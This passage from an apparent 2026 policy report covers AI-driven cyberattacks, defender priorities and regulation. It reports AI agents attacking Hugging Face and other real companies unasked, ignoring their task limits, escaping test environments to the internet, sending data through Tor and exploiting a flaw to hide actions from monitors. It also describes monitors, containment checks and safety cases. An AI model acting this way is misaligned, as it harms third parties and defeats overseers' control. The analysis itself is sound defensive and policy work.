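Open-weight models limit the head start further. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview as quickly.

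How much the lag helps defenders depends on how fast they repair flaws. If they repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, a four-month lead lets them repair 48% before attackers get an equally good model, and a seven-month lead lets them repair 68%. If they repair only 3% a month, a seven-month lead lets them repair just 19%. A head start therefore helps a large software company much more than a small firm that rarely installs updates, and the small firm may be worse off after a release that the large company wanted.

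OpenAI's compromise for Astra gives the public a version with strict filters and gives a small group of testers the advanced hacking abilities before other defenders get them. The company expects the filters to obstruct legitimate security work more than it would like. A defender who has to wait for approval may leave a flaw open for longer.

Delaying a model's release to customers can reduce misuse, but it does much less to prevent unauthorised actions by the developer's own agents. The developer can continue to use the model internally, where an agent may have privileged access and fewer filters. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, for instance, ran on an unreleased model.

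### Filters for customers and agents inside the company

A filter on customers' requests does not stop an agent that never passes through it. At OpenAI, nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so neither searching for customers with bad intentions nor blocking criminals' accounts would have helped.

However, the same filters may work if a company also uses them on its own agents. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards its customers had at the time would have prevented the break-in. Attacks are easier to stop in hindsight, but if OpenAI is right, its decision to run the test without the filters was more to blame than the filters themselves.

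OpenAI now treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate dangers, and says unauthorised actions need safeguards during development as well as after release. For Astra, it monitors the reasoning and actions of both customers' agents and its own, and can stop a run automatically. It may therefore stop long tasks by mistake, even ones unrelated to hacking. The monitoring may also miss things, because Astra has more control than its predecessor over what appears in its written reasoning, as Campus Technology notes.

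A developer with a fixed safety budget still has to choose where to assign its engineers. Having one more engineer improve how agents refuse criminal requests may not make internal tests any safer, and having that engineer isolate the tests would not protect people harmed by a customer's crimes. Monitoring agents' actions both in internal tests and in customers' use is probably a better use of scarce engineers than either job alone, provided someone is on duty to respond.

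### Testing a dangerous skill

To find out whether a model can carry out an attack, testers have to let it try. If the model fails with its safeguards on, the test might show only that the safeguards worked, and a criminal who got around them would have a more capable model than the test suggested. Anthropic calls it standard to run hacking tests without the safeguards that released models have. But this means testers remove a protection while telling agents to attack.

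AISI had also opened the internet to its agents, and Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising". OpenAI notes that the agents had no rules for the internet but did have a list of the simulated networks they could attack and of several systems they had to leave alone. A tester could reasonably want agents to have internet access, since human attackers download tools too, but a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

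Testers can turn off filters without giving agents internet access, which narrows the conflict. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other tests, and now requires a specific reason for granting internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. In July, its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

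Anthropic intended to keep its agents offline but failed in all four of the incidents it has now found. A tester who relies on a closed network therefore needs to check independently that it is closed, instead of trusting the instructions given to the model.

Simulations can provide some of the missing realism. AISI plans to add active defenders and security monitoring to its simulated networks, which would let it test how well a model attacks an actively defended network without exposing a real company to the attack.

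## What defenders should do first

Most measures against AI agents are not new, but few organisations can take them all at once. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026) describes criminals who used AI to speed up work on their tools, and concludes that this "does not change defensive priorities". Patching and stronger sign-in are still among the main defences. But agents leave defenders less time, so the order in which they take these measures matters more.

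### How quickly a patch has to arrive

A patch is a vendor's fix for a flaw in its software. Once a flaw is public, researchers often publish code showing how to exploit it, called a proof of concept, which attackers can adapt. For flaws with a published proof of concept, CrowdStrike (2026) found that 88% of the exploitation it saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release.

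The last column of the table estimates how often an attack arrives before the patch is installed, for an organisation that patches on a fixed schedule every T days, where T is at least two. It assumes that the patch already exists when the code comes out, that the code is equally likely to come out at any point in the schedule, and that attacks in the first 48 hours come at an even rate. On average, an attack in those 48 hours comes one day after the code. The chance that the organisation has patched by then is 1/T, so the chance that the attack arrives first is 1 − 1/T. The column multiplies this by 88% and adds a range for the other 12% of attacks, because CrowdStrike's figure doesn't show when they came.

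| Patching schedule | Average wait for the patch | Chance of patching within 48 hours | Share of attacks that arrive before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every 14 days** | 7 days | 14% | 82 to 92% |
| **Every 7 days** | 3.5 days | 29% | 75 to 84% |
| **Every 2 days** | 1 day | 100% | 44% |

Patching every week instead of every fortnight doubles the number of patching rounds but stops fewer than one in ten additional attacks. Patching every two days stops far more, but few organisations could do that for all their software, and a hurried patch can break a system that people rely on. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes a Verizon report in which organisations had fully fixed only 26% of a list of known exploited flaws in 2025 and took a median of 43 days. Patching a few systems very quickly therefore makes more sense than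 patching everything slightly faster.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) took this approach in June 2026, when it ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let the rest wait. Agencies have to check whether anyone can reach the system from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them full control. The most dangerous combinations have a deadline of three days, down from 14, according to TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that at one agency CISA examined, only 1% of flaws needed the three-day fix and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. It also reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited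 flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the deadline.

Even patching within three days may be too slow. The web software flaw React2Shell became public on 3 December 2025, together with its patch. Working attack code appeared the next day, and two Chinese groups were attacking within 24 hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). An organisation that took three days to patch would have finished on 6 December, two days after the attack code appeared.

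A system therefore needs some protection before the patch is installed. CISA lets agencies disable the vulnerable product or take it off the internet instead of fixing it at once (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). A vendor may also publish a workaround. When researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that let an intruder with a limited account take over a Linux machine, the makers of Ubuntu explained how to switch off the affected component until an update was ready, according to Koch. A website can use a filter to block requests that resemble the published attack, but an agent that keeps varying its requests may get past it.

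Putting a login page in front of a system can also help, although it doesn't protect against flaws in the login page itself. In Unit 42's Zhuhai case, login requirements stopped the agent at both of the programs it attacked by itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*.

Defenders then have to check whether an attacker got in before the patch. ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes CISA's warning that "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor". An intruder who has created an account or installed a program can keep using it after the owner fixes the original vulnerability.

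CrowdStrike's 88%, like the company's other counts, covers mainly attacks on its own customers. It describes the timing of attacks that happened, so it does not show how likely any particular unpatched system is to be attacked. It leaves out attacks on flaws for which nobody had published code. SiliconANGLE describes the
 figure as measuring the gap before attackers pick up the code. If it counts only the first attack on each flaw, many more attacks may follow over the next weeks, and a weekly schedule would stop more of them than the table suggests.

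The figure is also not evidence that AI caused the speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's researchers say the pattern began before the strongest models were used to find flaws, though they expect the time to shrink further.

### The order of the other tasks

Koch's schedule has companies improve sign-in and backups in the first 30 days, work on faster patching and monitoring over the next two months, and then turn to controlling their own agents. This order is mostly sensible, since the early tasks are fairly cheap and protect against many kinds of attack. But companies should probably start with the few systems that anyone can reach from the internet, because attackers find them quickly.

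| Task, in order | Stage of an intrusion that it interrupts | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Patch or shield systems on the internet, and take control panels off it** | The search for targets and the break-in | Attackers may come within hours, and removing a panel can take minutes |
| **2. Phishing-resistant sign-in** | The break-in, when the attacker uses somebody's account | An attacker with a valid login does not need a software flaw |
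| **3. Backups that an intruder cannot alter** | Extortion over locked or deleted files | They help even when every other measure has failed |
| **4. Removal of stored secrets** | The move from one machine to the next | Old keys may work for years, but finding them all takes time |
| **5. Division of the network** | The move to other machines, and the copying of data | It can take months and may disrupt ordinary work |
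| **6. Automated detection and response** | Every stage after the break-in | It needs trained people and works better on a tidy network |

How soon an organisation needs to control its own agents depends on what they can do. A company that has none can leave this step until later, but one whose agents can already send money or delete files should limit them in the first week.

### Sign-in, secrets, networks and backups

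Criminals increasingly break in by phoning employees. They pose as IT support and persuade an employee to type a password into a fake login page, or to let them control the computer through genuine software such as Microsoft Quick Assist. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) explains that these attacks often bypass security tools because the login is valid. CrowdStrike reports that break-ins of this kind doubled in the first half of 2026, and that one gang stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

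A passkey is a sign-in method that stops the fake-page version of this attack. The employee's device holds a secret key and uses it only with the real site's address, so a fake page gets nothing the attacker can reuse. The employee also has no code to read out over the phone.

Passkeys don't stop an employee from handing over control of a computer that is already signed in. They also don't reliably stop device-code phishing, in which the attacker starts a login on his own machine and persuades the victim to approve it on the genuine site. CrowdStrike saw monthly attempts at device-code phishing rise fifteenfold in the first half of 2026. A company that doesn't need device-code login can turn it off. The helpdesk also needs a rule for resetting accounts, such as calling the employee back on a number already on file, because a criminal who persuades the helpdesk to register a new passkey can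 get in without the old one.

Administrators manage servers and websites through pages called control panels, few of which need to be open to the whole internet. In the Cairn campaign, agents that had failed elsewhere found an open panel and used it. An organisation can search for its own addresses from outside, as an attacker would, and move every panel it finds behind a private connection.

Stored secrets are passwords and keys left in program code, old emails, shared folders and backups. Agents are good at exploiting them because they can read everything they find. In the Vapor Panda campaign, a Greek government body's keys from 2022 still worked. CrowdStrike later advised replacing keys after any suspected leak, including those in historical backups, according to National Law Review. Deleting the file is not enough if someone may already have copied it.

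Closing one of several small gaps can stop an intrusion. According to Help Net Security, an agent in the same campaign presented a sign-in message without a valid signature at a pharmaceutical company, combined it with a second flaw to reach a cloud service that can hold a server's credentials, and eventually gained access to an administrator's account. CrowdStrike recommends checking those signatures, using the stricter version of the cloud service, and limiting which accounts may run commands. Any one of these measures might have stopped the agent on that route, though it would probably have tried another.

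In a divided network, each machine can connect only to the machines it needs. An intruder who controls a receptionist's computer, for example, can't reach the payroll server directly and must first find a way through a guarded connection. These barriers would probably have slowed the agent in Kaspersky's case, and defenders can see the connections they block. TechFinitive's *CISA issues guidance on how organisations can handle the “Patch Apocalypse”* reports that, in CISA's practice attacks, network division and good logging were among the factors that could determine whether defenders noticed an intruder quickly.

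Backups protect against extortion only if the intruder can't delete them, so at least one copy should be offline or in storage that even an administrator can't change for a set period. Paying the ransom is a poor substitute, as the JadePuffer attack shows, because it left data that the victim could not recover. A copy with a backup supplier is also not enough by itself, as customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup discovered. Koch recommends testing that the data can be restored at least once within the first 30 days, and having a plan for working without email or shared files. Backups don't help if a thief threatens to publish the data he has copied.

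### Detecting 1,500 commands an hour

Adam Meyers's figures for ARTEX are more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person typing. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to read an alert and decide what to do, a human intruder can issue up to 10 commands in that time, while the agents issue more than 375. iTnews reports that Google saw one ARTEX sequence produce 27 events in 23 seconds, which would be over before anyone had opened the alert.

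The speed also makes the agents easier to notice, since an employee's account that suddenly runs commands every few seconds is probably not under the employee's control. But backup programs and administrators' scripts work just as fast, so a limit on speed alone would raise many false alarms. Comparing each account with its own normal behaviour works better. Defenders can also plant a false password where no honest user would look and treat any attempt to use it as an alarm, since agents that try everything they find are quite likely to try it too.

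CrowdStrike also advises defenders to search for names that ARTEX leaves in commands and folders. This takes little effort, but an attacker can change the names. Its more useful advice is to put detection software on every machine, including servers that nobody can reach from the internet. CrowdStrike sells such software, but there is independent reason to follow the advice, since The Vanguard USA reports that the Vapor Panda operator told his agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's product.

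Since people can't react in seconds, software has to make the first response. This is safe when mistakes do little damage and are easy to reverse. Suppose a rule suspends any account that behaves like an agent, and each day it wrongly suspends one account in 1,000. A company with 2,000 staff would lock out two innocent people a day. The company could tolerate that if each of them could get back in after a ten-minute call, but if the rule erased their laptops, the company would soon have to turn it off.

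Good candidates for automation include signing a user out, suspending one account, cutting one laptop off from the network and blocking an unusual upload. A person should approve erasing machines, deleting data or shutting down a system that patients or customers depend on. Koch similarly recommends using AI to sort alerts but requiring human approval for destructive actions.

Attackers can also turn automatic responses against the defender. If a system suspends an account after five wrong passwords, an agent that guesses thousands of passwords a minute could lock out most of the staff. Blocking the source of the guesses is safer, and administrators should keep an emergency account that the automatic rules can't suspend.

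### Controlling the organisation's own agents

Many companies do not know how many agents they run, because any employee can connect one to a mailbox or a shared drive. An inventory should list each agent, the person responsible for it, its tools and the data it can reach. It also helps analysts tell a harmless agent from an intruder's, which is hard when both use an employee's account. CrowdStrike found that investigations set off by AI agents were growing 2.5 times as fast as those set off by people.

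Koch therefore recommends that each agent have its own account, with narrow permissions that the company can withdraw. Without access to old email, the invented haulage firm's agent would not have found the supplier's password, whatever it tried. Limiting permissions in this way, known as least privilege, is also the most direct remedy for the excessive freedom that Juhan Lepassaar, of the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticised in his interview with ERR News.

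Human approval works best for a few actions that nobody can undo, such as paying a new supplier, deleting records or publishing a file. Koch would require it for any action that changes something, but someone who has to approve 200 requests a day will probably stop reading them. A company can reduce the number of requests by making actions reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for 30 days. The software that carries out the action has to enforce the approval, because the agents at Hugging Face knew the limits of their task and still ignored them.

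A company also needs a way to stop an agent, and should test it before an emergency. Ending the program may not be enough, since a scheduler can restart it, other agents may be continuing its work, and its passwords still work. In a drill, staff should stop every copy, cancel the passwords and check that nothing is still running. If that takes 40 minutes, an agent working at ARTEX's speed could issue 1,000 commands before it is stopped.

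Defenders should also protect access to AI models. SiliconANGLE reports that in May 2026 an attacker gained administrator rights in a cloud account, filled in the form that unlocked its AI models, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes at the victim's expense. A spending limit on the account would have capped the bill, and an alert on unusual use might have exposed the break-in.

### What AI can do for defenders

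Lepassaar pointed out that AI models are better at finding flaws than at repairing them. A plausible reason is that an agent can often show that a flaw is real by making the program fail once, while a repair has to stop every version of the attack without breaking anything else the program does. Somebody also has to test the repair on real systems.

Test scores give only rough support for the gap. Zhuo and colleagues collected the best results published by February 2026. Agents scored 77.8% on one test of detecting flaws but 12.9% on another, and 22.3% on a test of repairing them. The two detection scores differ so much that the choice of test clearly matters as much as the skill being tested. Models have also improved much since then, so the figures don't show what they can do now.

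Most organisations rely on others to write patches but have difficulty installing them. Suppose a team can install 50 patches a month and 60 arrive, so its backlog grows by 10 each month. If AI helps researchers find more flaws and 90 patches arrive, the backlog grows by 40. CrowdStrike's researchers think the strongest models are probably already increasing the number of disclosed flaws. A defender may therefore gain more from AI that identifies which machines have a flaw, and which of those an attacker can reach, than from AI that finds more flaws.

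Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to go further and use attacking agents on their own systems to learn how an intrusion would unfold. They propose confining these agents to audited practice networks and using the results to train agents that can only defend. That caution is justified, because Anthropic's agents attacked a real company during an exercise that was supposed to be closed. An ordinary company that tries this should block every address outside the test at the network level rather than rely on telling the agent where to stop.

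There is still little evidence that AI reduces successful break-ins. Zhuo and colleagues argue for a policy, and Koch reviews other people's findings, so neither measures how many attacks AI has prevented. Koch warns that AI helps most where a company already has good records of its systems and tested procedures. A company that doesn't know which servers it owns should list them first.

### How official guidance compares

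CISA's directive is the most specific official advice because it sets deadlines and gives a method for choosing what can wait. It binds only federal civilian agencies, though CISA encourages others to follow it. It may also affect suppliers, since agencies must review their contracts with companies that run systems for them, as *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains.

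Koch cites a 2025 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI would almost certainly shorten the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, leaving defenders less time to respond. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck told CyberScoop that CISA's directive resembles guidance from Britain and India. The NCSC also said in November that attack frameworks give up stealth for speed, which supports investing in detection, at least until stealthier ones appear.

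Lepassaar describes ENISA's technical guidance on secure AI as written for developers, so it is more useful to a company that builds its own agents than to one that needs to know which server to patch immediately. For companies that only use agents, Koch points to joint advice published in April 2026 by American, Australian and other security agencies, which recommends introducing agents gradually, monitoring them and keeping people in charge. None of this conflicts with the order above, but a company that followed only CISA's rules would still be exposed to criminals who phone the helpdesk.

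### A small firm with little money

A firm with 15 employees cannot watch its network at night or patch by hand every two days. Forrester analyst Erik Nost expects smaller organisations to struggle with CISA's timetable, according to TechTarget. Yet in an ENISA survey that Koch cites, 90% of small and medium-sized businesses said a security problem would seriously affect them within a week.

The cheapest step is to reduce what the firm has to defend. It can close remote-access pages it doesn't use, turn on automatic updates, and replace its own mail or shop server with a hosted service whose provider installs the patches. The firm then depends on the provider, but a specialist will usually patch faster than an owner who does it at weekends. The next steps are to set up passkeys, which many services offer at no extra charge, for email, banking and administrator accounts, and to copy important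 files every week to a disk that is unplugged afterwards. The firm should also confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by calling a number it already had.

Koch recommends that a firm with money left over buy managed protection for its computers, in which an outside company watches for intruders, and suggests that small firms share such services. The firm should also ask its IT provider in writing how quickly it patches systems exposed to the internet and who answers the phone at night. It should agree in advance who will help after a break-in, since a firm without a contract may have to wait.

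## What policymakers should do first

It makes sense for governments to start work on both threats now. Companies can patch their own servers, but they need governments to arrest intruders in other countries and to inspect AI developers' training runs. Governments can expect early results only against criminal use. Police can already act against people who use agents to break into computers, because hacking is a crime in most countries. Methods of controlling much stronger AI systems, and international agreements about them, will probably take years.

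### Arrests and reports of criminal use

Arrests address misuse and can begin at once. South Korean police have already arrested a ring that used ARTEX. Nobody has measured how much arrests reduce agentic crime, but each arrest may now prevent more crime than before, because one operator can do the work of many. A single cluster, perhaps one person, was behind 90% of the attack projects that NorForge tracked.

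Raising the risk of arrest can also deter attackers more than raising the price of using models. In the earlier hypothetical example, the hacker broke even on targets worth $650 once the risk of arrest was included. Doubling that price would raise the break-even value only to $700, while doubling the chance of arrest would raise it to $1,250.

The main obstacle is that attackers often live abroad. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, can ask each other to preserve computer records quickly while a slower formal request for copies goes through. Russia and China have not joined, and several of the attackers described earlier seem to work from China. But China already works with the United States against telephone and online fraud. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times,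 President Xi Jinping said in November that this work had produced good results and could go further, though the article gives no figures. Extending it to hacking for money seems more achievable than getting China's help against its own state hackers.

Police also need to learn about the crimes. An AI company that runs a model for its customers can see which addresses an agent attacks, sometimes before the victim notices. A law could require the company to keep those records, warn the victim and tell the police. A successful break-in in the Cairn campaign took about 23 hours, so a warning to the shop the same afternoon might have prevented one, while a report to the police three days later would not have.

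A badly drafted reporting duty would overwhelm the police with false reports. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to criminals. Its detector catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The police would receive 900 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one in 12 would be correct. Limiting the duty to cases where the agent has broken into someone else's system would remove most of the false reports, but it would also miss some attacks at an early stage.

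Part of this duty already exists in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, says the EU's AI Act obliges companies to monitor their most capable models after release and to report serious incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But providers outside the law's reach can ignore such duties, and attackers can switch to them. The Zhuhai attacker used DeepSeek to run his autonomous attacks, and OpenAI could only close an account.

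### Staged access and open-weight models

Staged access means giving defenders a model's strongest hacking abilities before anyone else, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The company plans to widen access and loosen Astra's filters for defenders through its Daybreak programme. Governments can encourage staged access without a new law, so it can help within weeks.

A flaw that OpenAI disclosed in October shows why the head start matters. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had its own agents attack its defences during a pause in training in September. They found the flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software relies on. An attacker could have used it to run code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their public source code in February, without knowing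 that it was a security problem, but did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw. For months, anyone with a strong enough model could have compared the old and corrected code and worked out the attack, as Google's analysts say exploit_agent does with other software.

One repaired tool doesn't show how many break-ins staged access prevents. A better measure would be how many of the flaws defenders find get fixed on users' machines before attackers exploit them. Governments could also ask that the first group given access include the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, not only large security companies.

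Open-weight models limit how long any head start lasts, since they trail closed ones on cyber tasks by only four to seven months. A government that wants to slow the spread of open-weight models can act before publication or regulate the companies that run the models for others. A restriction on the model itself has to come before publication to work, because people who have downloaded the parameters will keep them whatever a regulator orders. But a national restriction does not bind foreign developers, and it also takes free models away from defenders, including hospitals that don't want to send their records to an AI company.

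Rules for hosting companies are less drastic. Many ARTEX users apparently rent DeepSeek's models over the internet, and a host can watch for attacks and close accounts. The law firm WilmerHale expects the US Congress to look more closely at companies that host Chinese open-weight models (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). Rules for hosts would not cover DeepSeek's own service or criminals who run the models on their own computers. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would instead prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The act would need an exception for people who use such software to test models.

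The most defensible policy is probably to test each strong open-weight model before publication and hold back only those that would make criminals much more capable than the models they can already download. The main benefit would be a few more months to patch vulnerable software. The delay might also reduce the risk of losing control, since an agent running on a public model can copy itself elsewhere without having to steal the model's parameters.

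### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force over companies that build general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After the summer's break-ins, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

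On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission says only that it is studying the companies' answers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. Four months is too short to judge whether the powers have changed what the companies do.

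They may also not cover the stage where the trouble started. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover the summer's incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official says it can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers still dispute what the Act covers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

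Recalling a product would not have stopped most of the agents at Hugging Face, because they ran on a research model that OpenAI had never sold. If the Act does not cover internal tests, European lawmakers should probably extend it to them before adding new duties for released models.

### Audits and state laws in the United States

Several American states have moved faster than Congress. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. Illinois's bill SB 315 relies on independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

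Audits could start reducing unauthorised agent actions within a year or so, because auditors can reliably check for some of the mistakes that cause them. Anthropic's agents reached real companies because of a misunderstanding about whether a test environment had internet access. An auditor could find such a mistake by trying to open an outside website from inside the test. No auditor has a comparable test for whether a model has acquired aims that it would defend against shutdown, so the effect of audits on the chance of losing control depends on unfinished research.

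State AI laws may not last. An order President Trump signed in December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge them in court, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. In Congress, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Trahan is now reworking their FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

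The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in June, combines many of the instruments. Developers would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because this power covers internal use, it would reach a model like the one that led the Hugging Face attack. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, but this would help only with systems still running on computers the company controls.

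Other bills would let victims sue the operators and developers of agents that hack into systems. Liability could reduce both misuse and unauthorised agent actions, since a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it.

Democrats won both chambers in November, but they can't pass most laws alone. A Senate minority can block an ordinary bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so with 56 seats the Democrats need at least four Republicans even for a law that Trump accepts. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone votes, the Democrats, who have at least 259 House seats, would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. For that reason Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for a light-touch law that the president would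 sign. Mandatory incident reporting is probably the best candidate, because it gives the government information without restricting which models anyone may build.

### Evaluators, safety cases and conditions for a pause

Checks before a product's release come too late to prevent accidents during training and testing. In his September essay, Amodei therefore proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

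There is already some evidence that outside review helps. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Evaluators can find a flaw in a single visit, but they need continued access to confirm that it stays fixed. If the company can end that access at will, it can avoid unwelcome findings.

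A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce them. Before a large training run, an AI developer might claim that its agents can't reach the internet without somebody noticing. It would then have to describe the barriers, show what happened when testers tried to get past them, and say who can stop the run at any hour. A reviewer who rejects one step can ask for better evidence for it.

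OpenAI's tests after the September incident show how such evidence might look. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out every route, so a reviewer would want to know how hard any remaining ones were to exploit.

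A safety case can support a claim about containment today, but nobody yet knows how to write a convincing one for a system that understands its tests and might behave well only while people are watching. This is a good reason to require simple safety cases early, because developers and reviewers will need practice before they have to handle difficult ones.

Safety cases could also set the conditions for a pause. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. The pause led to repairs, but OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to fix and when to restart, and about three weeks passed before the public learned that training had resumed. A better arrangement would name the triggers beforehand, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and require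 an outside evaluator to confirm the repairs before work resumes. Companies could write these conditions into contracts with their evaluators without waiting for a law.

### Incident reports and public evaluators

Incident reports help against both threats, because investigators often can't tell at first whether a criminal directed an agent or the agent acted on its own. Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had received reports from the companies but still lacked an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

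A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI discovered the break-in after 54 days and told the Australian government after 84. Under a rule like New York's, which allows 72 hours from discovery, the government would have known after 57 days, 27 days sooner. To shorten the first 54 days, a law would also have to make companies search their agents' records regularly. OpenAI's own search since July has led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

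Reports are useful only if competent people read them. The US government's evaluator, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how recent leadership and staff changes have affected the evaluator's capacity and independence. The firm also says staffing and budget cuts have weakened CISA, which is trying to set up a centre where companies can share information about AI-related attacks.

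Governments should fund public evaluators early, even though the results will take time, because they can't hire experienced staff in the week after a disaster. A public evaluator can test models for hacking skill, so that police and defenders know what to expect, and for signs of resistance to human control. It can also publish results that a company would rather keep quiet. The UK AI Security Institute has done a good deal of this, including disclosing attacks by its own agents.

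### The dispute over pacing

The measures so far would let AI development continue at whatever speed companies choose. Some people think the speed itself is the problem. A public letter in July 2026 was titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei's essay took up the phrase and called for companies to coordinate on speed and for countries to cooperate.

Others want to go further. In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. In a September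 poll that AP describes, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing too fast, though this doesn't show that they would support a halt.

Trump has refused to slow AI down. In September he called fears of AI taking over "a hoax" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*) and said that all the country needed was a smart president (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). After the elections he softened his tone, telling *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", but he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

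That objection grows more serious the longer the pause lasts. Suppose the best Chinese models are four to seven months behind, as the leading open-weight models are on cyber tasks. An 11-day pause at every American company would then use up 5 to 9% of the lead, and a 30-day pause would use up 14 to 25%. A year's pause would use up all of it unless China paused too. Short stops to repair a known fault are therefore compatible with Trump's concern, while Irreplaceable's halt would need either an agreement with China or a willingness to fall behind.

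People who favour pacing also have to explain what the extra time is for. OpenAI patched its test environments in eleven days, but learning how to control a much more capable system would take longer. A long pause without a research programme might leave that problem unsolved and make investors impatient. Pacing is most persuasive when each pause has a stated purpose and a test for ending it.

### The White House Accord and the US–China dialogue

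The administration's alternative to regulation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It sets out four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord prescribes no testing method and sets up no common auditor, so each company can pick its own.

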